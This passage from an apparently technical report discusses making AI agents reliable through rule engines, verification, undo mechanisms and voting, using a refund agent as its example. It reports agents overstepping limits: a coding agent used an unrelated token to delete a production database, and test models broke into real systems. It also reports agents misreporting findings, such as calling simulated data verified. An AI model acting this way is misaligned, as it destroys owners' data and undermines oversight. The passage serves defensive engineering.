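The single-run success rate rose from 39% to 48% on the airline tasks and fell from 52% to 50% on the retail tasks, though both differences could be due to chance. The airline gain became clearer over repeated runs. An improvement is plausible because a forbidden cancellation already counts as a failed task, and an agent that the engine has stopped can still do the right thing. But the airline agent made only a third as many changes as before, which accounts for part of the drop in violations.

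Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, got a similar result with four short hand-written checks. They found that 78% of an airline agent's failures produced no error message, because the booking system accepted any well-formed request. The checks raised the agent's success rate from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a repeat with three times as many runs gave almost the same gain. Nearly all of the gain came from one check, which blocked ineligible cancellations and was right all 161 times it fired. Another check was right only 5% of the time, so the shop should count false alarms for each rule separately, as it does for its employees. The extra checks added little in a retail setting where the tools already refused invalid requests.

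### Proving the checker or the plan

A rule engine is itself software and can have bugs. Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues (2025), in *VeriGuard*, try to prove that the checking code is correct. Their system first asks the user about anything ambiguous in a security request. A model then writes a checking function in Python, along with formal conditions that it must meet. After automated tests, a program called a verifier tries to prove the statement

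{precondition} function {postcondition}

The verifier tries to prove that whenever the precondition is true before the function runs, the postcondition is true afterwards. For a refund, the precondition might be that the amounts are valid numbers, and the postcondition might be that the function returns "allow" only if the refund is at most the price paid, at most $100 and the first on that order. If the proof fails, the verifier's error message goes back to the model, which tries again.

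On a benchmark of attacks on agents, VeriGuard cut the average attack success rate from 52% to zero with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The proof may have contributed little to this result. A simpler defence, in which a model judged each action directly, also stopped every attack, although the agent completed only 40% of its tasks, compared with 63% under VeriGuard. When the researchers added VeriGuard's components one at a time, the attack success rate reached zero before they added the proof.

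The proof also covers only the function. In the experiments, a model reads the agent's logs and fills in the function's inputs. If the model reads $400 as $40, the function will work correctly but approve the wrong amount. The shop can avoid this weakness by having the harness copy the amount directly from the tool call.

He and colleagues use proofs to check the agent's plan. Before the agent calls any tool, a model writes a plan that spells out each step and branch. Dafny, an automated verifier, checks that every call meets the tool's requirements, that the plan can't get stuck, and that every path through it follows the policy. For example, it rejects a plan that cancels a booking without checking whether the passenger has already flown. During the run, a monitor checks each call against the same conditions. If the monitor blocks a call, the agent can see from the plan what it can do instead.

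The plan also lets a harness enforce required actions. Blocking calls can prevent a second refund but can't ensure that the agent writes to the customer. The system by He et al. checks in advance that every successful path includes the required follow-up, and checks again when the task ends. The shop's harness could likewise keep a case open until the agent has written to the customer.

Across 207 tasks and four models, this system had no violations, while the best other method reached 93% compliance. Counting only runs without a violation, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded on 90% of retail tasks with this system and 47% with the best alternative. An agent can still fail most of its tasks without breaking any rules, though. The same model finished only 19% of a set of long computer tasks, such as managing files and editing documents.

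Reaching zero violations depended on the monitor. With proofs but no monitor, GPT-5.4-mini still broke a rule in 20% of airline tasks, partly because agents don't always follow their plans. The monitor also enforces the same conditions that define a violation, which makes the zero less surprising. Yu and colleagues counted violations with a separate set of rules and found that some remained, which is probably closer to what a company would see if it checked its agent against the full policy.

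### Lost tasks, delay and cost

The table gives one result for each of the main systems. The tests differ too much for a ranking.

| System and test | Measured by | Violations or attacks | Tasks completed | Delay or cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec, household robot | Wang, Poskitt and Sun | Dangerous tasks carried out: up to 79% → 0% | Safe tasks: 59% → 54% | 1–3 milliseconds per check |
| Progent, banking | Yu and colleagues | Successful attacks: 46.5% → 5.6% | 79% → 63% without attacks | Extra model calls for each task |
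| NOMOS, retail | Yu and colleagues | Changes that broke the policy: 30.8% → 6.9% | 52% → 50% | Microseconds per check |
| VeriGuard, mixed attacks | Miculicich and colleagues | Successful attacks: 52% → 0% | 42% → 63% under attack | A model call to fill in the inputs |
| Soteria, retail with Claude Opus 4.6 | He and colleagues | Violations in 114 tasks: 17 → 0 | 54% → 90% | $0.37 → $0.64 per task |

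The checks take almost no time. Most of the delay comes from having a model write new rules or plans for each task. *Sapien* (2026) describes an engine that keeps track of earlier actions. Each check took under a millisecond, but writing the policy took an average of 148 seconds per task on a benchmark of long tasks. The shop can avoid this delay by writing its rules once, because the same rules apply to every refund.

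Soteria's extra 27 cents per task would cost the shop $2,700 a week, while having an employee check every request would cost $10,000. Proving a single plan in advance and reusing it for every refund would cost much less. He et al. needed a few hours to write and check the 24 to 41 conditions for each benchmark.

Lost tasks can be a bigger expense than delay. On AgentDojo, *Sapien*'s engine rarely blocked anything, but 11 of the 20 tasks in which it did so failed. What the agent learns after a block makes a large difference. Miculicich and colleagues compared several responses:

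| Response to a violation | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| End the whole task | 0% | 0% |
| Block the action | 0% | 38% |
| Block only the suspicious tool call | 0% | 45% |
| Explain the violation and ask for a new plan, without blocking | 12% | 62% |
| Explain, ask for a new plan and block the tool call | 0% | 63% |

The refund engine should therefore block the call and return the failed condition to the agent. If the agent can't find a permitted alternative, it can pass the case to an employee.

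Some work is hard to bound without also blocking legitimate requests. In AgentDojo's workplace-chat tasks, Yu and colleagues tightened one rule so that the agent could act only on people and addresses the user had named. This stopped the last 15 of 105 attacks that were still succeeding, but it cut the share of ordinary tasks completed from 57% to 14%, because legitimate requests also involved details the agent had to look up. A refund is easier to bound because the order record shows who paid and how much.

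### Where the risk moves

Enforcement can make a written invariant hold whatever the model does. *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (Samani and Atkeson, 2026) illustrates this with an experiment in which GPT-4 planned how to rearrange blocks. Its first plan was valid for 40 of 100 problems. A conventional program checked each plan against the rules and sent back the errors, and after revisions GPT-4 had valid plans for 88. A robot that ran only approved plans would never have carried out an invalid one, although it would have left 12 problems unsolved. This guarantee would hold however badly GPT-4 planned, as long as the rules were right, the program applied them correctly, and every plan went through it.

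The specification may be wrong or incomplete. *ToolGuardian* (2026), which describes another rule engine, warns that a deterministic checker will apply a wrong rule or miss an exception as consistently as it applies a correct rule. In Yu and colleagues' retail test, 21 of the 40 remaining violations fell under two clauses that the compiled rules didn't cover, one of which limited where the agent could send a refund. Even He and colleagues, who reviewed their conditions clause by clause, had to correct some and add others after seeing the results.

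The refund contract above has the same gap, because none of its invariants restricts which account receives the money. The shop is safe only while the refund tool has no field for an account. If an engineer adds one for customers whose cards have expired, the agent could send money to a stranger without breaking any of the contract's conditions. The contract also limits the refund on each order but not the total across orders. An agent that approved every request could pay out up to $1 million a week, so the shop also needs a daily ceiling.

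The checker may also be wrong. Suppose the shop adds the account field and a rule to check it, but the rule doesn't work for the 1% of orders paid with two cards. If the agent names the wrong account in 1% of those cases, one payment a week goes to the wrong account, which is ten times the shop's allowance for severe errors. The true figure could be higher, since the agent is probably more likely to make mistakes on unusual orders.

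Rules can also conflict. Yu and colleagues' program checks each rule separately, so it can accept two rules that are each sound but together block everything. An engineer also has to decide whether a call goes through when the checker crashes. It did in Reddy and colleagues' experiment, but the engine should block the call if it makes a payment.

The last risk is misconfiguration. AWS's gateway checks only the tool traffic that passes through it, so a tool with a direct connection to the payment system would bypass every rule. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic described tests in which it told its models that they were working in a simulation. A configuration mistake had left the test environment connected to the internet, and in four incidents the models broke into real outside systems. Anthropic also faulted the models for discounting signs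 that their surroundings were real, but without a working boundary, only the models' judgement protected the outside systems.

A company can test the agent's limits by trying to break them. Before launch, after every change and once a day, a script could use the agent's credentials to attempt a $101 refund, a second refund on the same order, a refund on another customer's order, and a direct call to the payment system. The script should use test accounts so that a faulty limit doesn't lose real money. If any attempt succeeds, the harness should stop the agent until someone finds out why.

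Even with perfect rules and a sound boundary, the agent can choose the wrong action from those it is allowed to take. Suppose 60 of its 100 wrong refunds a week break a condition in the contract, and the other 40 are misjudgements, such as paying for a kettle that the customer dropped. Enforcement stops the 60, but the remaining 40 are still four times the shop's target. It doesn't prevent wrongful refusals either, since an agent could refuse every refund without breaking an invariant. But the contract limits the damage, because none of those 40 refunds can exceed $100.

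## Making actions reversible and containing those that are not

A wrong refund costs the shop little if someone notices it before the money leaves, or if the shop can recover the money afterwards. The contract lets through 40 misjudged refunds a week, so the damage they do depends on which actions the shop can undo and for how long.

### Three classes of action

An action is reversible if the shop can restore the earlier state exactly, compensable if a second action can repair the first, and irreversible if neither is possible. The refund agent's first seven actions only read or calculate, so there is nothing to undo. The class of the other three depends on what goes wrong:

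| Action | Class | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Update the order record | Reversible | Restore the old values |
| Put a refund in a queue | Reversible | Delete the entry |
| Pay the right customer the wrong amount | Compensable | Pay the difference or ask for it back |
| Pay a stranger | Usually irreversible | None the shop can rely on |
| Send a message with the wrong payment date | Compensable | Send a correction |
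| Send a message with another customer's address | Irreversible | None |

The safest approach is to class each tool by its worst realistic outcome, so the message tool counts as irreversible even though most of its errors are harmless. The class can also change over time. For example, an order record is easy to restore only until the warehouse acts on it.

*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) sorts actions by a second property, whether software can delay their effect. Nobody can unsend an email, but software can hold it in a queue until the rest of the task has succeeded.

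### Dry runs and staged commits

A dry run calculates what an action would change without changing it. For a refund, the harness requests a preview from the payment tool, checks that the preview lists one payment of the expected amount to the original card, and then makes the real call. The payment system must still check for earlier refunds, because an employee may have refunded the order since the preview. Dry runs are most useful for bulk changes. If an agent is supposed to correct one order and the preview lists 4,000, the harness can block the action.

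A staged commit holds back all of a task's effects until the end. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Cordon*, divide it into three phases, which in the shop would work like this:

1. The agent prepares its changes on a copy of the order record, while the harness puts the refund and the message in an outbox.
2. Code validates everything together. The refund and the message must agree on the amount, and both must go to the verified customer.
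3. If the checks pass, the harness commits by saving the record, releasing the refund and sending the message. Otherwise it discards all three.

Checking the effects of an agent's calls together can expose errors that checking each call alone would miss. In an example from Chen and colleagues, an agent investigating an outage reads logs that contain a secret key, summarises them, and prepares a message to the team's chat. Each step is routine, but the message could disclose the key.

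A commit can still fail halfway. Mohammadi and colleagues point out that a software layer above the tools can't make actions in two outside services succeed or fail together. If the refund goes through and the email server then fails, the customer has the money but no message. The shop should release the refund first, because a late message does less harm than a promise of money that never arrives.

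### Holding periods

A holding period delays the final step to leave time to find errors. The harness queues each refund for release 24 hours later. Employees and programs check the queue and cancel any incorrect refunds they find, and the payment system releases the rest.

If one refund in 1,000 is wrong, and the shop catches 99% of the wrong ones during the hold, the rate of wrong refunds that become final is

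0.001 × (1 − 0.99) = 0.00001

An agent that handles 10,000 refunds a week and gets one in 1,000 wrong issues ten wrong refunds a week. If the company holds each payment for a day and employees catch 99% of the errors in that time, the error rate falls to one in 100,000, or one wrong refund every ten weeks. As with human approval, the hard part is catching the errors, and a delay doesn't do that by itself. If employees catch only 80%, the final rate is one in 5,000, or two wrong refunds a week.

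A hold gives slower evidence time to arrive. A program can compare a day's refunds and find the same photograph in a dozen claims, or the courier may report that it delivered the parcel intact. Customers who hear about the decision straight away will often object if they are offered too little, but probably won't if they are offered too much.

The shop can use its own records to choose how long to hold refunds. Suppose it found 60% of past wrong refunds within a day and 75% within three days. A one-day hold would then let through 16 of the 40 misjudged refunds a week, while a three-day hold would let through 10, which just meets the target. Card refunds often take days to arrive, so many customers would hardly notice one extra day, but three would be harder to justify.

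### Checkpoints and compensating transactions

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a system's state. The harness saves one before a risky step and, if the step fails, restores it and continues from there. This works for files, databases and the agent's own memory, but not for a bank or an email provider, whose state the harness can't restore.

For those systems, engineers use compensating transactions, an approach that *POLAR* (2026) traces to database research from 1987. They write a repair for each step in advance. The harness keeps a list of completed steps and, after a failure, runs the repairs for those steps in reverse order. If the agent pays a refund and then updates the order record, but for the wrong order, the harness restores the record and then asks the customer to return the money.

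Undoing an action often requires information that the action destroys. *CoAgent* (2026) therefore describes tools built in three parts. The first saves whatever is needed to undo the action, the second performs it, and the third reverses it. A tool that deletes a database would first save its contents. Payments and emails to outside recipients have no step that reverses them, so the system delays them until earlier agents have finished.

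A task that touches several systems usually needs both methods. *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) proposes giving each task one identifier, which every system records with the task's changes. The software coordinating the agents (the harness) can then find all the changes, restore saved versions where they exist, and run compensating actions elsewhere. It also has to preserve changes made by people and other agents. If an employee has corrected the delivery address since the agent updated an order, restoring the whole order record would erase the correction, so the harness should reverse only the fields the agent changed.

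Support for reversing or containing actions is still uncommon in research on agents. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works.

### Repeated payments after a restore

Wang and colleagues give three reasons why standard recovery methods need changing for agents. The model generates each request anew, so a retry may differ from the original. A stored record can be intact and still be false. Restoring the agent's memory does not undo its effects on outside services.

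Conventional software makes retries safe by attaching a unique reference to each request. If a payment request times out and the program sends it again, the bank recognises the reference and doesn't pay twice. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) showed how this fails when the model writes the reference. In its experiment, an agent transferred money through a simulated bank and then crashed when another service returned a malformed response. The software restored a checkpoint from before the transfer. The checkpoint contained no record of the payment, so the agent made the transfer again with a new reference, and the bank accepted it. This happened in all ten trials with a restore and in none of the ten without one.

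The experiment used one model and a simulated bank, but Zheng and colleagues found user reports of repeated or leftover tool effects, including repeated card charges, for all 12 agent frameworks they examined. Setting the model's temperature to zero doesn't reliably help, because rounding differences in the hardware can still change its output. Zheng and colleagues propose having a second model compare each new request with a log of past ones, but they haven't built or tested this.

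Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Safe to Resume?*, produced a double payment under a single human approval with LangGraph, a widely used framework. To test whether changing when an action is recorded would solve the problem, they caused a failure between the action and the saving of its record in 96 workflows with payments, messages and other outside actions. When the agent acted first, recovery went wrong in 90 workflows, typically by repeating the action. When it recorded first, recovery went wrong in 93, typically by skipping an action that had never happened. These figures measure how often recovery goes wrong after such a failure, not how often such failures occur. Across 1,735 runs of ordinary benchmark tasks, they found unrecorded outside effects in only 2.3%, largely because few of the tasks used outside services.

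They also showed that records can be intact but false. In a staged attack, an agent removed malicious code from a project and a security scan passed. A rollback then restored the infected files but kept the scan result, and the agent released the infected version as verified. Something similar could happen at the shop without an attacker. The agent notes that an order has no earlier refund, the harness crashes, and an employee refunds the customer by hand. When the harness restores the agent, the agent's note is intact but no longer true.

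A safer way for the shop to restart a refund would be:

1. Before the first payment call, the harness creates a reference from the order number and saves it. The model never writes or changes it.
2. The payment system stores the reference with the result. If it receives the same reference again, it returns the stored result without paying.
3. After a restart, the harness asks the payment system whether that reference has been paid, and gives the model the answer.
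4. The harness reads the order, the earlier refunds and any approval again instead of trusting the agent's notes.

A refund's reference shouldn't depend on the amount, or a retry for $39 instead of $40 would look like a new refund. Approvals also need to be single-use, and the record of their use needs to be kept outside the agent. In Zheng and colleagues' test, a restored agent reused a spent approval in both attempts when the server checked only that the approval was genuine. A server that kept a list of used approvals rejected every attempt.

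*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends testing recovery by causing faults, rather than assuming from a design diagram that it works. The shop can crash the harness just after it issues a test refund, then check that the customer's account receives only one refund.

### Systems that let agents undo their work

In an early proposal, *GoEX*, Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argued that people often find it easier to judge the result of an action than to check the code beforehand. An agent could therefore act first if the user can undo the action or has limited the possible damage in advance. For example, their system would make deleting an email reversible by saving a local copy first.

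STRATUS uses undo when repairing faults in cloud services. According to *POLAR*, it groups an agent's repairs into limited transactions, keeps a stack of the executed actions, and uses a severity score to decide whether to keep or reverse them. *STRATUS* (Chen et al., 2025) reports that the system fixed at least 1.5 times as many problems as earlier agents on two benchmarks. The method suits cloud services because software can quickly measure whether a repair has made things worse, but the shop has no such check for a misjudged refund.

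Mohammadi and colleagues tested Atomix in a situation closer to the shop's. They ran 30 retail customer-service tasks from τ-bench and made 30% of tool calls fail in various ways. With Atomix, 57% of tasks succeeded without leftover changes or duplicates, compared with 0–7% for most of the alternatives. Simply restoring checkpoints and retrying did about as well, at 53%.

The difference appeared in a separate test of emails that should never have gone out, because the task behind them had failed or been cancelled:

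| Method | Invalid emails sent, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| No protection | 500 |
| Compensation after the fact | 400 |
| Checkpoints and retries | 200 |
| Atomix, with email wrongly classed | 300 |
| Atomix, with email classed as irreversible | 0 |

Atomix also sent all 500 valid emails. Two older methods matched its zero errors once the researchers set them up for email, though they needed more code for each tool. With zero errors in 500, the 95% confidence interval still includes error rates of up to 0.74%. Atomix doesn't check the content of emails, so if a task finishes normally, it would send a message containing another customer's address unless a separate check stopped it.

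Cordon adds checks on how data moves through a task. Chen and colleagues tested it on 45 workflows that each led to a forbidden effect, such as leaking a secret. Cordon blocked the effect in all 45, while a set of existing defences blocked it in 14. However, the researchers had rebuilt those defences in simplified form, so the comparison is better evidence about checking a whole task at once than about any commercial product.

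### The PocketOS incident

On 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, using Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software runs car rental businesses. *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business* (Aquino, 2026) describes the nine-second incident, based on the account of the founder, Jeremy Crane. The agent was working in staging, a test copy of the system, when it hit a credential mismatch. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway, using an access token it had searched for and found in an unrelated file. The volume turned out to hold the production database, and deleting it also deleted the backups.

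In his own post, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, Crane adds that he had created the token only to manage web domains and didn't know it could delete volumes. The agent also had written instructions not to run destructive commands unless asked. Different measures could have stopped the incident at each stage:

| Stage | Containment measure |
|---|---|
| The agent responds to a credential mismatch by trying to delete a volume | The harness ends the run on an access error and alerts a person |
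| It finds a token in an unrelated file | A sandbox that contains only the files the task needs |
| The token works on production | A token limited to staging |
| One call deletes the volume | A delay before deletion becomes final, or confirmation by a person through another channel |
| The backups disappear too | Backups stored elsewhere, which the same token can't delete |

Railway confirmed the main events. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, quotes Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, as saying that the agent had a token with full permissions and called an old interface that didn't delay deletions. Crane wrote that Railway's tokens couldn't be restricted, but Railway's Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says narrower tokens existed, while conceding that the set-up process didn't make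 the choice obvious.

The data also turned out to be recoverable. Crane had fallen back on a three-month-old backup, and for more than 30 hours Railway couldn't tell him whether it could recover anything newer. Cooper then restored the data within 30 minutes of contacting Crane. Railway kept separate disaster backups, and Abdelwahab explains that the deletion had only made the ordinary backups look unavailable.

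Railway already had the most useful safeguard, a 48-hour window for recovering deleted volumes, but it covered only volumes that people deleted through the website. A volume deleted through the programming interface was gone at once. Another customer had lost a volume this way 11 days before PocketOS did, and in the support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026) an employee explained that the 48-hour window didn't apply. Railway has since extended the window to deletions made through the programming interface. A company that gives an agent access to a service should test the undo function through the same interface the agent will use.

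### Capping losses that can't be undone

For actions without an undo, a company can still limit the total damage. The largest possible loss from refunds is

largest refund × refunds per hour × hours until the agent stops

The shop receives about 60 requests an hour. If it allows at most 120 refunds an hour, of up to $100 each, a fault that makes every refund wrong can cost $12,000 an hour. If it begins at midnight and nobody notices until eight, it can cost $96,000. With an average refund of $40, the shop normally pays out about $57,000 a day, so it could set a daily ceiling of $75,000, which would stop the faulty agent after a little over six hours. If the shop also held each refund for 24 hours, none of the money would have left by morning. The payment system should track the hourly count and daily total, because an agent restored from a checkpoint may have lost them.

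These limits stop sudden failures but not slow ones. The 40 misjudged refunds each week would never reach a ceiling, but together they could cost up to $4,000.

Rate limits protect customer data less well. At the estimated $20,000 per leak, 60 messages in an hour that each disclosed someone else's address would cost $1.2 million. The shop can't set the limit much below 60 without delaying ordinary replies, so the single-customer key and the fixed message templates are still the main protection. If about five replies an hour need free text, the shop can cap those at ten and pass any beyond that to an employee. If every free-text reply then leaked an address, the loss would be at most $200,000 an hour.

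## Lowering the error rate with repeated runs and independent checks

With the contract in force, the refund agent still misjudges about 40 requests a week, four times the shop's target for wrong refunds. The shop can try to lower this by running the agent several times and comparing the answers, or by having something else check each answer. Either method helps only if the extra runs or the checker misjudge different requests than the agent does.

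### Where errors enter a run

Wang and colleagues traced each of their 95 failed runs back to the earliest mistake that led to the failure. In the 88 runs from the larger of their two collections, that mistake came a median of 18% through the run. In a ten-action refund, this would be around the second action, long before the agent moves any money. In 42% of the runs, the agent made a wrong decision even though it had enough information. In 26% it invented something, such as a lookup it had never performed, and in 11% it misread or dropped information it had received.

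72% of the logs contained evidence against the mistake. In 88% of those runs, an agent had received the evidence and did nothing with it. One agent noted that a list of distances to gyms was "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified. An agent, tool or checker flagged a problem in 31% of the runs, but no response fully removed the error. Typically the agent made a new plan based on the same false belief.

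Restoring the agent to its state just before the mistake would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the fault was in a plan, a task description or a stopping rule, so a restored agent would have repeated it.

Claude, a language model, did the annotation. One instance read each run in full, followed a written protocol and tied each event to a specific step, and a script checked the format of its records. Wang and colleagues compared the results with existing human labels for the 88 runs, and the two agreed to within one step in 59% of cases. Some disagreement was to be expected because the human labels mark the decisive mistake, which can come after the earliest one. But no person has repeated the annotation on a sample, so the percentages are uncertain. The study also covers only failed runs, so it doesn't measure how often successful runs contain evidence that seems to contradict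 them, which would trigger false alarms from a checker that looks for contradictions.

Early mistakes are a reason to check the agent's findings before it decides on a refund, in addition to checking the refund itself. Source tracking was annotated as the most direct control in 20 runs, more than any other remedy. In the shop, the harness could do this by rejecting any claim about an order that doesn't point to the record it came from.

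### The arithmetic of majority voting

In a majority vote, three runs judge the same refund request, and the harness acts on the answer that at least two of them give. The runs only propose a decision, and the harness issues any refund once, because the shop could pay the customer up to three times if each run issued its own.

Suppose each run is wrong with probability p = 1%, and the errors are independent. The vote fails if two or three runs are wrong:

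3p²(1 − p) + p³ ≈ 0.0003

The error rate drops from 1% to 0.03%. Now suppose that a tenth of the errors are shared, so 0.1% of requests mislead every run. Each run still gets 1% of requests wrong, but only 0.9% independently of the others:

0.001 + 3 × 0.009² ≈ 0.0012

The error rate is now 0.12%, four times as high, and shared errors account for most of it. A hundred runs would remove almost all the other errors, but the shared 0.1% would remain.

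Voting over enough runs makes success nearly certain on requests that a single run usually gets right, and failure nearly certain on those it usually gets wrong. It would therefore remove almost all the errors of the erratic agent described earlier, which has a 10% chance of failing on any request. It would not help the predictable agent, which gets every gift-card order wrong.

*Odds Law* (2026) gives a rule of thumb that if the errors of n voters have a correlation of ρ, their vote share is about as steady as that of n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent voters. At a correlation of 0.1, a thousand voters are about as steady as ten independent ones. The error rate also depends on whether the shared errors mislead most of the voters or only a few. If they mislead most, there is a limit to how far adding voters can lower the error rate. *SoK* (2026), a paper on economic infrastructure for agents,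 proves that some committees have an error rate of at least ρ × e however large they are, where e is each member's error rate. For the shop, e is 0.4%, so a correlation of 0.25 could leave ten wrong refunds a week, the most its target allows.

The way the harness counts votes also affects the error rate. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) models nine workers that report in groups of three. If each group passes on only its majority answer, four wrong votes can beat five right ones, because two wrong votes are enough to win a group and two groups are enough to win overall. Adding up the individual votes from all three groups avoids this.

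### Programs that fail together

Long before language models, engineers hoped voting would make software more reliable. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the system uses the majority's output. The method depends on the programs failing independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether they do.

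Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification for a simplified missile-defence system, without discussing the work. After passing 200 tests, each program ran on a million random inputs. Six never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. Two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. If their failures had been independent, this would have happened on about 126.

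About half of the faults involved at least two programs. For example, more than one programmer forgot that three points lie on a straight line if the angle between them is 180 degrees, not only if it is zero. Shared faults turned up across both universities, and even the most experienced real-time programmer made some of them. This may be because parts of the problem were harder, so people working alone went wrong in the same places.

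In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with 69 combinations of coding tool, model and programming language. Of these, 48 produced a program that passed the 200 tests. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with 115 expected by chance. Ron and colleagues traced many of these failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification.

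Voting still cut the average number of failures per million inputs from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three, and about two thirds of all possible groups never failed. But if the programs' errors had been independent, the average group would have failed less than once.

Programs that are written differently can still fail on the same inputs, so *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) measures differences in code and shared failures separately. The shop should likewise check whether its models get the same requests wrong, and ignore how varied their explanations sound.

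### Shared errors in language models

Language models from different companies also make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On one public leaderboard with 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice. Two models with no publicly stated connection chose the same wrong option on 99.9% of the questions they both missed. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. More accurate models may therefore gain less from voting.

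Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, measured how correlated errors affect voting. They collected 174,384 yes-or-no verdicts from 28 models that checked facts, mathematical solutions, computer code and common misconceptions. Repeated votes from one model had a median correlation of 1.00, and a majority of three was hardly better than a single vote. Openly available models from different families had an average correlation of about 0.6. These correlations describe a hypothetical score behind each vote, part of which all the models share.

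For equally good models, Li and Hai derive the error rate that remains with unlimited votes:

Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p) / √ρ)

Here p is each model's accuracy, ρ is the correlation and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If each model is right 80% of the time and the correlation is 0.6, even unlimited votes reduce the error rate only from 20% to about 14%. The formula predicts a larger relative gain when errors are rare. The table applies it to the 40 misjudged refunds.

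| Votes on each request | Wrong refunds a week, independent errors | Wrong refunds a week, correlation 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 40 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 13 |
| 5 | 0.006 | 9 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 3 |

The right-hand column is a rough guide at best. Li and Hai's models made far more errors than the refund agent, and the formula may not hold for rare errors. The shop can measure the overlap directly by giving a second model 100 requests that the agent misjudged. If the second model gets 80 of them wrong too, a vote won't help much.

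If a wrong payment costs more than a delay, the shop may do better to require all three models to approve each payment, instead of a majority. In Li and Hai's tests, choosing the threshold based on the loss from each kind of mistake reduced the average loss by 13%, and also accounting for correlations increased the reduction to 16%.

Running the same model repeatedly helps only if its answers vary. *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026) had models vote on people's behalf. Claude gave the same answer in all five runs for more than 99% of voters, so the four extra runs made no measurable difference. Longer tasks leave more room for chance, and the business tasks mentioned earlier, on which agents often succeeded in some of 20 runs and failed in others, are better candidates for voting across runs.

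### MAKER and the million-step puzzle

The best-known success of voting is a system called MAKER. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used it to solve the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves disks between three pegs one at a time and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. MAKER made all of them correctly with a small model, gpt-4.1-mini. It works as follows:

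1. Each call to the model covers a single move. The model receives the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and returns the next move and the new position. It never sees the rest of the history, which could confuse it.
2. The system asks for the same move repeatedly until one answer is k votes ahead of every other.
3. It discards answers that are too long or in the wrong format, and asks again instead of repairing them.

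If each vote is right with probability p, and all wrong votes go to the same answer, the right answer wins with probability

p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k)

If one vote in 1,000 is wrong, a lead of two votes leaves about one wrong move in a million, and the whole solution would fail about 65% of the time. A lead of three, which Meyerson and colleagues used, leaves about one in a billion, and the solution would fail about once in 1,000 attempts.

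The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, s, so the total cost grows in proportion to s × ln s. Requesting several moves per call makes the cost rise exponentially with the number of moves in each call, because long answers seldom match exactly.

The discarding step matters because the errors were not fully independent. Answers longer than about 700 tokens (words or pieces of words) were wrong about 10% of the time, compared with roughly 0.1% for shorter ones. When the system repaired badly formatted answers and allowed long ones, the first two votes were both wrong on many more moves than chance would predict. Even with discarding, one move took 18 rounds to settle. The refund harness should likewise discard any decision with a missing field and run the model again, since the missing field may be a sign that the rest is wrong too.

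### Why refunds are harder than the puzzle

MAKER's result shows that a model can follow a known procedure for a very long time without error. Meyerson and colleagues put the strategy in every prompt, and they say they tested execution, not the ability to find a strategy. The puzzle also suits voting unusually well because every move has only one right answer, the system can compare answers character by character, and a short description of the position contains everything the model needs. In a trial on 10,000 random moves, two separate runs had no errors in common. Such errors are mostly random slips, whereas Li and Hai's models probably misunderstood the same cases each time.

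Most office work can't be broken down this way. In a refund, the parts that split easily into small steps, such as comparing dates and adding up prices, are better left to ordinary code. The hard part is deciding whether a photograph shows damage in transit, and nobody knows how to break that down into smaller questions with certain answers. If the model misreads a certain kind of photograph nine times out of ten, voting across repeated runs will give the wrong answer even more often than a single run.

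Meyerson and colleagues took a first step towards tasks that come without a procedure. In a preliminary version, some agents propose ways to split a task and others vote on the proposals. This system did well at multiplying large numbers, but multiplication already has a known method.

Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026), who work for the software vendor Lyzr, applied a similar approach to invoices, customer support and contracts in *The Six Sigma Agent*. They report 3.4 errors per million actions, using up to 13 votes from models that are each wrong 5% of the time. That figure is hard to reconcile with the correlation of 0.08 they measured between different models' errors. With that correlation, their own formula gives an upper limit of about 0.4%, or 4,000 errors per million. A rate of 3.4 per million is within that limit, but it would require that the models almost never agree on a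 wrong answer. They also found that voting fails on tasks that are ambiguous or need specialist knowledge, and the shop's 40 misjudgements probably include many of both.

A theoretical follow-up, *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026), places MAKER in a general model of agents that check each other's work. The paper describes the match as only structural, because MAKER relies on repeated random samples while the theory assumes checks that are always sound. To catch errors that repeat across runs, the shop needs a check that uses a different method or different information.

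### Tests, validators and model judges

A checker, like a human reviewer, can accept wrong outputs or reject correct ones. Its false-acceptance rate is the share of errors it misses (one minus its catch rate), and its false-rejection rate is its false-alarm rate.

A test compares a program's output with known answers. If those answers are right, correct work rarely fails, but faulty work can still pass. All 27 of Knight and Leveson's programs had passed 200 tests, but 21 later failed at least once. Tests suit coding agents better than agents that handle refunds, because the shop has no known answer for a new request.

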